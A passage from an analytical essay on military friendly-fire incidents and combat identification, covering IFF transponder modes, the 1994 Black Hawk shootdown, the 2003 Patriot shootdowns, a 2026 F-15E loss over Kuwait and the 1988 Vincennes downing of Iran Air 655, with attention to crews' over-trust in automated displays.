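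Soldiers on foot would have had no set anyway. In Afghanistan in 2002, American fighter pilots mistook a night training exercise for an attack, and one dropped a 500-pound bomb that killed four Canadian soldiers and injured eight. When Stars and Stripes (2003) recounted the case just before the invasion of Iraq, experts still disagreed about how much had improved since 1991.

### Sharing positions

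American tanks had no compasses in the 1991 Gulf War, because an ordinary magnetic compass does not work inside 60 tons of steel. Crews got lost and strayed into other units' fire. In many of these cases, a better map would have helped more than a transponder. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a RAND study of 83 mock battles at the Army's training centre in California, where lasers stand in for shells. The study examined 18 cases of fratricide. In half of them, the shooter could have avoided the mistake just by knowing where the neighbouring unit was. In another third, the shooter needed to know where individual friendly vehicles were. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were close together, and only an identification device would have reliably helped. These proportions depend on the terrain, and early data from a smaller range in Germany suggested that misidentification mattered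 more there.

By the 2003 invasion, many American units carried Blue Force Tracker, a network in which each vehicle finds its position by satellite and reports it to other crews, who see it as a symbol on their screens. The symbol shows where an equipped friend was when it last reported. If the report is three minutes old, a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour has since moved two kilometres. An empty patch of map may contain an ally without the equipment, a vehicle whose set has lost its link, or infantry. The gunner must also match the symbol on one screen to the shape on another, often in a few seconds.

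A wrong report of a friendly unit's position can be more dangerous than no report. In one near miss in 1991, a group of American tanks had stopped to wait for a second unit, which confirmed by radio that all its vehicles were behind the tanks. Two Iraqi tanks crossed in front, and the Americans destroyed them. Minutes later two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving the same way. Everything the crews had been told suggested that these were Iraqi too. But one gunner saw in his thermal sight that they had the hot wheels typical of American infantry fighting vehicles, and he called out to hold fire. They were the second unit's scouts. Radio reports had placed them behind the tanks and heading north, but they were ahead of the tanks and heading west.

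### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

Aircraft have carried transponders since the Second World War, and by 1991 American aircraft and ships used a standard called Mark XII. It has several modes of question and answer, most of them unencrypted. Mode 4, the encrypted one, works only if both aircraft have loaded compatible keys, so a valid reply is strong evidence of a friend.

The weak point was distributing the keys, which people had to deliver to every unit, guard and replace often. Some American air-defence units in Europe complained that handling the keys was so much work that they could not train properly with IFF. Another difficulty was that few allies used Mark XII. The United States could give a temporary partner the equipment and change the keys when the partnership ended, but the partner would keep the technology and could use it with its own keys.

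Strict identification rules can also endanger friendly forces. Critics alleged that IFF requirements stopped American pilots early in the 1991 air war from firing at an Iraqi fighter, which then shot down a US Navy jet. The Pentagon was unsure what had happened but thought at the time that a surface-to-air missile was responsible.

The United States and its NATO allies adopted Mode 5 to replace Mode 4, with the changeover due around 2020. Mode 5 uses newer encryption and ties each message to the time of day, so a recorded message soon becomes useless. An aircraft can also use it to broadcast its position without being asked. A valid reply is now harder to forge and carries more information. But silence is as ambiguous as before, and a friend may now also fail to answer because a clock is wrong.

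### Recognising an aircraft by its echo

Soon after the invention of radar, operators noticed that a propeller changes the returning signal in a characteristic way. The spinning blades inside a jet engine also shift the echo's frequency slightly, in a pattern that depends on the engine. A fighter can use this pattern to tell another fighter from a transport aircraft without needing a reply from the other aircraft.

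However, the method identifies engines, and aircraft of different types can share an engine. The Office of Technology Assessment cites the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport. Conversely, some American F-16s have General Electric engines and others have Pratt & Whitney engines. The radar must also view the engine from a suitable angle, which is hard to arrange in a turning fight.

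A second approach uses very short radar pulses. An ordinary pulse lasts about a millionth of a second and is about 300 metres long, so an aircraft shows up as a blob. A pulse of a few billionths of a second is roughly a metre long, short enough to separate the echoes from different parts of the aircraft. A computer can compare the pattern of these echoes with a catalogue of known aircraft, though some look alike from certain directions. A trade journal noted that the Soviet Su-27 resembled the American F-14 from the front or rear, and that its forward part could resemble an F-16. Designers must also keep secret which features the computer compares, so the system is hard to share with allies.

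Even a perfect match identifies only the type of aircraft, which both sides may fly. The experts the office interviewed thought that no single passive sensor would be good enough, and that reliable identification would have to combine several sources.

Air forces lacked such a system, so they kept fighters and missile batteries apart. Friendly aircraft were banned from each battery's zone, where the battery could fire at anything, and fighters patrolled elsewhere. This separation was difficult with the long-range Patriot missile, which could reach almost everywhere the fighters flew. In 1991 commanders forbade Patriot crews to fire at aircraft. Friendly aircraft strayed into the Army's defended areas many times and no American missile battery shot one down, but Patriot also did almost nothing to defend against enemy aircraft. A force under attack from the air cannot use this safeguard. IFF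 faults contributed to the loss of friendly aircraft to Patriot missiles in 2003 and of a Navy jet to the cruiser *Gettysburg* in 2024.

### The Black Hawks, 14 April 1994

Three years after the war, American, British, French and Turkish aircraft were enforcing a ban on Iraqi flights over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters carrying allied officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser through the area, killing all 26 people aboard. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, later reviewed the military's investigations, and its *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) corrects the official account on several points.

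Each day, the F-15s were supposed to search the zone by radar before any other aircraft entered, so their pilots had reason to think that no friendly aircraft were there. But the helicopters were already inside, and the daily flight schedule listed them only "as required", without times, because their crews could not predict their movements.

At a distance, the F-15 pilots queried the two slow radar contacts by IFF. The equipment had four modes.

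| Mode | What a reply contains | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of 32 general codes | The helicopters used the code for outside the zone. The F-15 pilots reported no reply. |
| 2 | One of 4,096 codes, specific to an aircraft | The helicopters used the right code. The F-15 pilots received no reply. |
| 3 | An open code that civil aircraft also use | Nobody used this mode in the zone. |
| 4 | An encrypted answer | The lead pilot saw a friendly reply for about a second. |

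The wrong Mode 1 code probably explains less than the Air Force's investigation board thought. The board's president blamed it for the lack of a Mode 1 reply, and other Black Hawk crews told GAO that they routinely kept the outside code and that nobody had ever told them to change it. However, a later Air Force analysis found that, with the settings the lead pilot described, several of his queries should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. An AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, was receiving both kinds of reply from the helicopters at the same time.

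Investigators never explained the Mode 4 failure. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said his first query had received a positive Mode 4 response. Nine days later, he testified that the response had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment anomaly. The crash destroyed one helicopter's transponder. Tests on the other transponder showed that it had been switched on, but not whether it had worked fully.

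The pilot's reading of that one second deserves more attention than the wrong code. Suppose, with invented figures, that a friend's faulty transponder replies to only one query in ten, and that something other than a friend produces a false friendly reply once in a thousand queries. One friendly reply followed by three silences then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.073 if the aircraft is a friend and 0.001 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.001 if it is not, so the pattern is about 73 times as likely with a friend. The brief encrypted reply was at least a reason to slow down, and such a reply should count for far more than several silences unless the equipment is known to produce false friendly replies much more often than once in a thousand queries.

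The rules required the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight, so each made one pass. The lead pilot, who worried about ground fire and about hitting the terrain, saw them for three or four seconds. His wingman saw them for two or three seconds from farther away. The lead pilot took the Black Hawks for Hinds, the Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stubby wings, where Hinds carry weapons. He saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, and told GAO that he assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He conceded that they could have been Syrian or Iranian Hinds. The board judged that the pilots probably could not have seen the helicopters' markings at that speed, height and distance.

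When the lead pilot asked for confirmation, the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman said afterwards that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The board thought the lead pilot could reasonably have taken the answer as agreement that they were Hinds. The wingman never told the lead pilot that he had been unable to identify them.

The AWACS crew could have stopped the attack. They knew that Black Hawks had flown into the zone, and the helicopters' IFF replies appeared on their consoles, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, and nobody told them about the helicopters. The Black Hawk crews were on another radio frequency and could not hear these exchanges. A senior officer aboard the AWACS was listening and had the authority to call off an interception, but he did not expect the pilots to fire so soon.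 Standing orders required the pilots to report this kind of interception to him, and they had not. A week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored his colleague's order to break off from an Iraqi aircraft.

The pilots had no need to hurry. The helicopters were slow, threatened nobody and were flying away from the Kurdish security zone. According to the mission director, the F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the no-fly zone. As at Minab, a second look would have had almost no downside. Officials told GAO that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots may have contributed, because F-16 pilots had scored all the recent kills and two F-16s were due in the area 10 to 15 minutes later.

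An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes. A court-martial acquitted the AWACS crew's senior director, the only officer tried, and the Air Force barred both pilots from flying duty for three years. Starting the day after the shootdown, commanders made several changes that required no new identification technology. They put helicopter flight times on the schedule, required a spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode 4 worked before it entered the zone, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades.

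### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters in Kuwait. The firm facts come from one short statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It puts the loss at 11:03 p.m. Washington time on 1 March, shortly after 7 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait, during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and the cause was under investigation. *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject* (Jennings, 2026) reports that neither government said which Kuwaiti unit had fired.

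The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the first reports, wrote that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Many people had assumed that a missile battery was responsible. The defence news site TWZ (2026) could not confirm the Journal's account but found it plausible. Video showed one jet spinning down with its tail fins gone and its engines on fire, and everyone survived. This suggests the jets were hit from behind by small missiles rather than by the larger warheads of most ground-based missiles. CENTCOM declined to comment, but its phrase "air defenses" can cover fighters as well as missile batteries, so the Journal's account does not contradict it.

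In *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, Binnie (2026) reports that in June three men with hidden faces told Iranian state television they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait below 50 feet and bombed an American camp. They said the raid confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. CENTCOM's statement confirms that Iranian aircraft were among the attackers that day, so such a raid could have happened. But the men had no way of knowing why a Kuwaiti pilot fired, and by June newspapers had already reported the single F/A-18 that their story relies on. Binnie still described the report about that jet as uncorroborated.

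If the press reports are right, the case resembles 1994. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of jet carry IFF, so a wrong code or a faulty set could explain a missing reply. A missing reply would not justify firing, since Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye when other methods fail. It was daylight, and an F-15E is much larger than an F-5 and has two tail fins instead of one. The pilot presumably also knew that American jets were helping to defend Kuwait. But the American F-15 pilots in 1994 had time to spare, while the Kuwaiti pilot may have believed he had none because drones and missiles were coming in. To tell which safeguard failed, investigators would need to know whether he queried the jets, what reply he got, if any, and how closely he looked, and none of this is public.

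In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) cited a Congressional Research Service tally of four F-15Es lost in the campaign, three of them to friendly fire. The misidentification had still not been fully explained.

On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. Iranian drones and missiles had again been threatening ships and American forces nearby. Two days later the US military gave its first public explanation, a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). If the finding holds, an ally's incompatible equipment cannot explain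 the loss, because both aircraft were American.

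## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen, after the batteries' computers had reported incoming missiles. A third jet fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking it. In the two Patriot shootdowns, software made the first identification, whereas a pilot identified the other aircraft in northern Iraq in 1994 and probably over Kuwait in 2026.

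A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit at screens. The radar measures each object's height, speed and course. The computer compares these with stored criteria and displays a symbol for a friend, an unknown aircraft or a type of missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly.

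The batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. They had no air-defence role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Because no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The crews did not know that their targets were aircraft.

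### The Tornado, 22 March

At 2:48 a.m. in Kuwait on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, instantly killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

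The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which concluded that the Tornado's descent had matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were "very broad" and covered missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), so any warning of an Iraqi one was false.

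A crew that checked the IFF result gained less new evidence than it seemed to, because the computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile.

Ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 IFF before engine start and found it working. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew theirs had failed. The Patriot battery had a working Mode 4 interrogator but no codes for the unencrypted Mode 1.

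The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the other Tornado's transponder was working. With more information, the crew might have seen two aircraft on a published route to an allied airfield, only one of them sending a transponder signal. The RAF board thought the crew would then have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

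Accounts of the crew's decision time range from under ten seconds to three minutes, perhaps because they measure different intervals. The RAF board, which had the flight recorder and the witness statements, put it at about one minute. The board also judged that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command's investigation blamed the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence. The Patriot crew had followed procedure and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Its list is more useful for preventing another shootdown, because some transponders will always fail.

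According to The Cove, the battery was also under "weapons tight", an order that allows fire only at objects positively identified as hostile (UPI, 2003). The order did not protect the Tornado, because the computer's label counted as positive identification.

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Central Command said in a statement that Fox News carried. It is the only anti-radiation missile known to have hit a Patriot in that war.

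Less is public about this incident than about the two shootdowns. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the battery's fire-control system had tagged the F-16 as hostile. UPI repeated a Washington Post report that the crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode, which would have left nobody there to stop a launch. But Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the battery, recalled in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that people there mistook the explosion for an Iraqi mortar attack, so the reports of artillery may have originated with the American missile. The published accounts do not establish whether the F-16 answered an IFF query or how long the radar had been following it.

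The pilot also made an identification, and he had little evidence for it. According to the Defense Science Board, he mistook the Patriot for an enemy missile system. The military news site Trench Art, citing Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, reports that Patriot radars had regularly locked on to allied jets, so a lock-on was weak evidence of whose radar it was. A pilot under threat has few ways to find out more and may be killed if he waits.

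### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before a battery fired, so they had crews put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from the Karbala area to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to the battalion command post, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected the track and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Like the Rangers in Khowst, the operators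 treated agreement as confirmation, although radars of the same type, running the same software, can make the same mistake.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives more detail from unnamed Army sources. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery, and the track looked more credible than any false one the soldiers had seen. Before the war, intelligence officers had told them to expect missiles with chemical warheads in that area.

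The tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant for the battery to prepare. He had forgotten, or never knew, that the battery was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. In that mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Two missiles destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

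The crew could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources said the interceptors had launched before anyone looked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's crew saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". That crew also had orders to launch, but it was farther from the supposed threat and had more time. Its officers examined the flight data and did not fire. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay what the crews had seen.

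Central Command said that operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley's explanation is that radar interference created a track where there was no object. In this account, the interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3 that carries its own radar, flew to the predicted place, searched for a missile and found White's jet. The physicist Theodore Postol suggested something similar in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He thought that Patriot radars close to one another may have picked up each other's beams, and that the computers may have linked the resulting false targets to real aircraft.

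If Hawley is right, a perfect transponder might not have saved White, because its reply would have identified his jet but not removed the phantom missile from the screen. Patriots had already fired at phantom targets in 1991 because of electronic noise from other American equipment, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

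Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to one. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American batteries, of which nine were of missiles and two, or 18 percent, were of friendly aircraft.

The error rate looks very different when it is measured against flights. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, or about 0.005 percent. That is a far lower rate than the invented one percent used earlier to explain base rates, and still nearly one engagement in five hit a friend, because there were so few missiles. To bring the share down to one percent with nine missiles, the number of mistaken engagements, *f*, would have to satisfy

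*f* ÷ (9 + *f*) = 0.01, so *f* ≈ 0.09.

That is about one mistake in 450,000 sorties, less than a twentieth of the actual rate. Even this understates the difficulty, because many aircraft passed more than one battery. About 60 batteries were deployed, and the board estimated that a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions.

The 18 percent share depends as much on how many missiles Iraq fired as on how Patriot performed. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had hit all of them and the same two jets, the share would have been about 0.2 percent. The figure is also uncertain because it rests on two events. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for two cases out of 11 runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

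The Defense Science Board thought the batteries' largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was not well suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also said Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. It found that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share tracks as people assumed they did, so a battery could be "very much alone".

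### Why crews trusted the display

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory why his crews had come to trust the Patriot system so completely. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry files, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

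They traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out whether people could do those jobs. Tests had repeatedly shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the developers never fully corrected this, and the crews' training did not include the warnings. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, its units adopted a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised set drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's board of inquiry wrote that the system was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

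There had been many warnings before the shootdowns. In a 1988 exercise, Patriot batteries simulated firing on half of the friendly jets that strayed into their zones when radios and IFF were jammed, and on 6 percent when IFF was restored, according to research that UPI cites. CBS News lists simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. A battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks before the invasion, but Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait did not hear about them. When false tracks appeared in Kuwait too, Riggs heard a trainer from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, say he could not reproduce them for practice.

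Hawley had warned the Army about this kind of over-reliance in 1992, so he had an interest in being proved right. His study also worked back from two accidents and had no comparison group of crews trained differently. Still, the RAF board and the Defense Science Board both concluded that crews had learned to trust the software, though all three inquiries drew on some of the same evidence. The battery that spared White's lead aircraft complicates this explanation, because it belonged to the same force and its officers did question the display. Riggs's sources attributed the difference to time, and training may have mattered more at the batteries that had almost no time.

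### What a veto is worth

In 2003, Patriot operators could block automatic launches against a particular target, order a ceasefire or destroy an interceptor in flight. People often describe automatic weapons as safe because of controls like these. The Army's board wanted a reprimand for the tactical director who failed to stop the engagement of White's jet. Hawley thought this was judgement in hindsight, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

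A veto helps only if the person knows something the machine has not already used. Suppose a crew sees only the missile symbol and, out of general caution, blocks half of all engagements at random. Based on the 2003 figures, the crew would spare one friendly aircraft and let through four or five enemy missiles, on average. Two in 11 of the remaining engagements would still be against friendly aircraft. A crew that also checked the object's speed might have stopped both mistaken shots without blocking any correct ones.

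The cases in which people held fire fit this pattern. The southern battery had flight data and time to read it. The day after White died, the screens of the battery that Riggs had accompanied showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Its commanders had lost contact with their command post and had authority to fire, but they did not believe the screens and waited. Before the invasion, a Raytheon employee had burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers who were watching a missile symbol. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy jet.

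Requiring a person to approve each attack would not have been enough either. According to the RAF, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado themselves, after the checks their procedures required. In White's case, a person who did not intend to fire gave the order that caused the launch. Hawley concludes that when a crew is badly trained, an automated weapon is effectively fully automatic, whatever its official mode. He also doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then stepping in within seconds.

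A Pentagon official told UPI that another possible safeguard was to leave the system on automatic against missiles but prevent it from targeting aircraft. This would not have prevented either shootdown, because the computer had not labelled the planes as aircraft.

### The missiles Patriot stopped

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors recorded enough of eight engagements to confirm success, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Riggs reports that the first interception, on 20 March, protected a camp with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

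Claims from the 1991 war gave reason to doubt the 2003 intercept figures. During that war, President George H. W. Bush told Raytheon's employees that Patriot had stopped 41 of 42 Scuds, but congressional investigators later concluded that it had downed no more than four of 47. Postol told the Los Angeles Times that he would believe the new figures only when he saw the data. The 2003 claims have better support because the board relied on sensors outside the Patriot batteries. But the missiles Iraq fired in 2003 were also easier targets than Scuds, because they were slower and did not break up in flight.

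Firing too late could have been disastrous, and waiting is more dangerous against a missile than against an aircraft. UPI describes a 1995 simulation in which crews waited 60 seconds after acquiring an aircraft before firing. Fratricide fell by 86 percent and no extra enemy aircraft got through, because friendly aircraft that strayed from their routes returned within 79 seconds, while enemy aircraft stayed off them for at least 90. But CBS News reports that an operator has only seconds to decide once the screen shows an incoming ballistic missile. A crew that waited a minute might therefore never fire.

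After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because approval could easily have come too late. No more Iraqi missiles arrived, so the restriction did no harm, but commanders could not have known that. Hawley still wants a high level of automation for defending against mass missile attacks.

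### What changed, and what did not

The British set out to fix the failures they controlled. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a control authority test every aircraft's IFF with a question and reply after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the transponder could fail. By May 2004 the RAF was carrying out both recommendations.

American commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command posts, better classification software and new procedures as improvements. The Defense Science Board also wanted Mode 4 repaired, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control for operators. The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team at the battalion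 command post, as the Research Laboratory had urged.

A 2006 test of the new software and the larger team was discouraging. Simulated fire still hit friendly aircraft "all-too-frequently", in Hawley's account, under conditions like those of 2003, with dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network links. The crews had attended their courses but had not reached the required standard. The later request to release the software to units barely addressed these problems.

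The IFF equipment did improve. By 2013 the Army was fielding a Mode 5 interrogator for Patriot, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. In September 2016 the Army began operational tests of another software version, and DOT&E still listed better combat identification and fewer false tracks among the upgrade's aims.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But it had not made their training substantially longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. In tests that departed from the script, he wrote, crews were still making the same mistakes as in 2003.

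## The cruisers Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a wrong label from their computer. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite mistake when they came to believe that an airliner was a fighter diving towards them, although their computer was tracking it correctly. In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American jets after the equipment that should have marked them as friendly had failed. Both ships had Aegis, the system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, though *Vincennes* had an earlier version, as American Homefront Project (2025) notes.

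### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

In the summer of 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate *Stark* by mistake in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, and Washington had since told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

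On the morning of 3 July, *Vincennes* and the frigate *Montgomery* were fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Seven minutes later, two missiles from *Vincennes* destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's tapes recorded what its radar and computers measured, second by second. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could therefore compare the crew's testimony with this data.

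| | What the tapes show | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode 3, which civil aircraft use, throughout the flight | One reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s had used |
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent, to 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 380 knots at the end | Increasing, to 445 knots in the ship's later report |
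| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Off the line that airliners usually kept to, and apparently veering towards *Montgomery* |

The Mode 2 reply probably came from a different aircraft. The identification supervisor had a separate IFF set that picked up replies only from a fixed distance, even as the selected aircraft moved. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the set was still picking up replies from the airfield after the airliner had left. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather that day carried radio waves unusually far. The ship's main computer, which matches each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode 2 reply from the airliner. But the supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put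 that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

### How expectation shaped what the crew saw

One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show he had heard. No one else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

The tactical information coordinator did the most to reinforce the label. He feared that the gunboats were distracting his superiors, and he called out reports whenever the voice circuit was free. By the end he was reportedly yelling. He said that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, although his own console would have shown a climb. The senior air-warfare officer had the same figures in front of him but passed the reports to Rogers without checking. He testified that he knew these people to be reliable and had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers could not have seen the error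 on the large screens, because they did not display altitude.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised Fogarty that this might be a case of "scenario fulfillment". A person under stress who is sure that an attack is coming may unconsciously reject information that doesn't fit that expectation and misread other information to make it fit. On *Vincennes*, the holiday warning and the gunboats had made an air attack plausible, and the stray IFF reply seemed to identify the attacker. After that, the aircraft's failure to answer the radio looked hostile.

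Most of the reasons that Fogarty lists for Rogers's decision would have applied equally well to an airliner. *Vincennes* was about a mile from the centre line of the airway, so any airliner on that route would have flown almost straight at it. Airliners and fighters both used the airfield at Bandar Abbas. The aircraft's speed fitted either type, because an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and an F-14 on patrol flew at 350 to 400. The attack on *Stark* and the holiday warning made an attack more likely in general, but were not evidence about this aircraft. The strongest evidence for a fighter was the reported Mode 2 reply and the reported dive, and both reports were false.

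The airliner's radio silence was also weak evidence. *Vincennes* sent warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, and addressed some of the military ones to an "Iranian F-14". The warnings on the civil frequency gave a course and speed but not the airliner's IFF code, which would have let its pilots recognize that the warnings were for them. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening. According to Snopes, nobody on *Vincennes* tried the air traffic control frequencies, where a civilian pilot was most likely to respond.

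Past challenges may have misled the crews as well. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times. Iranian military aircraft received 125 of those challenges, and airliners received only two. A sailor who judged by that record would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But the ships challenged only the aircraft that worried them, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July.

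About 18 miles away, the frigate *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled judging that it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The captain decided it was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it emitted no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. He noted its altitude as 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not in a gun battle. Still, he and his crew had much the same evidence and reached the right conclusion. The published timeline, which has many deletions, shows no message from *Sides* telling *Vincennes* of this judgement.

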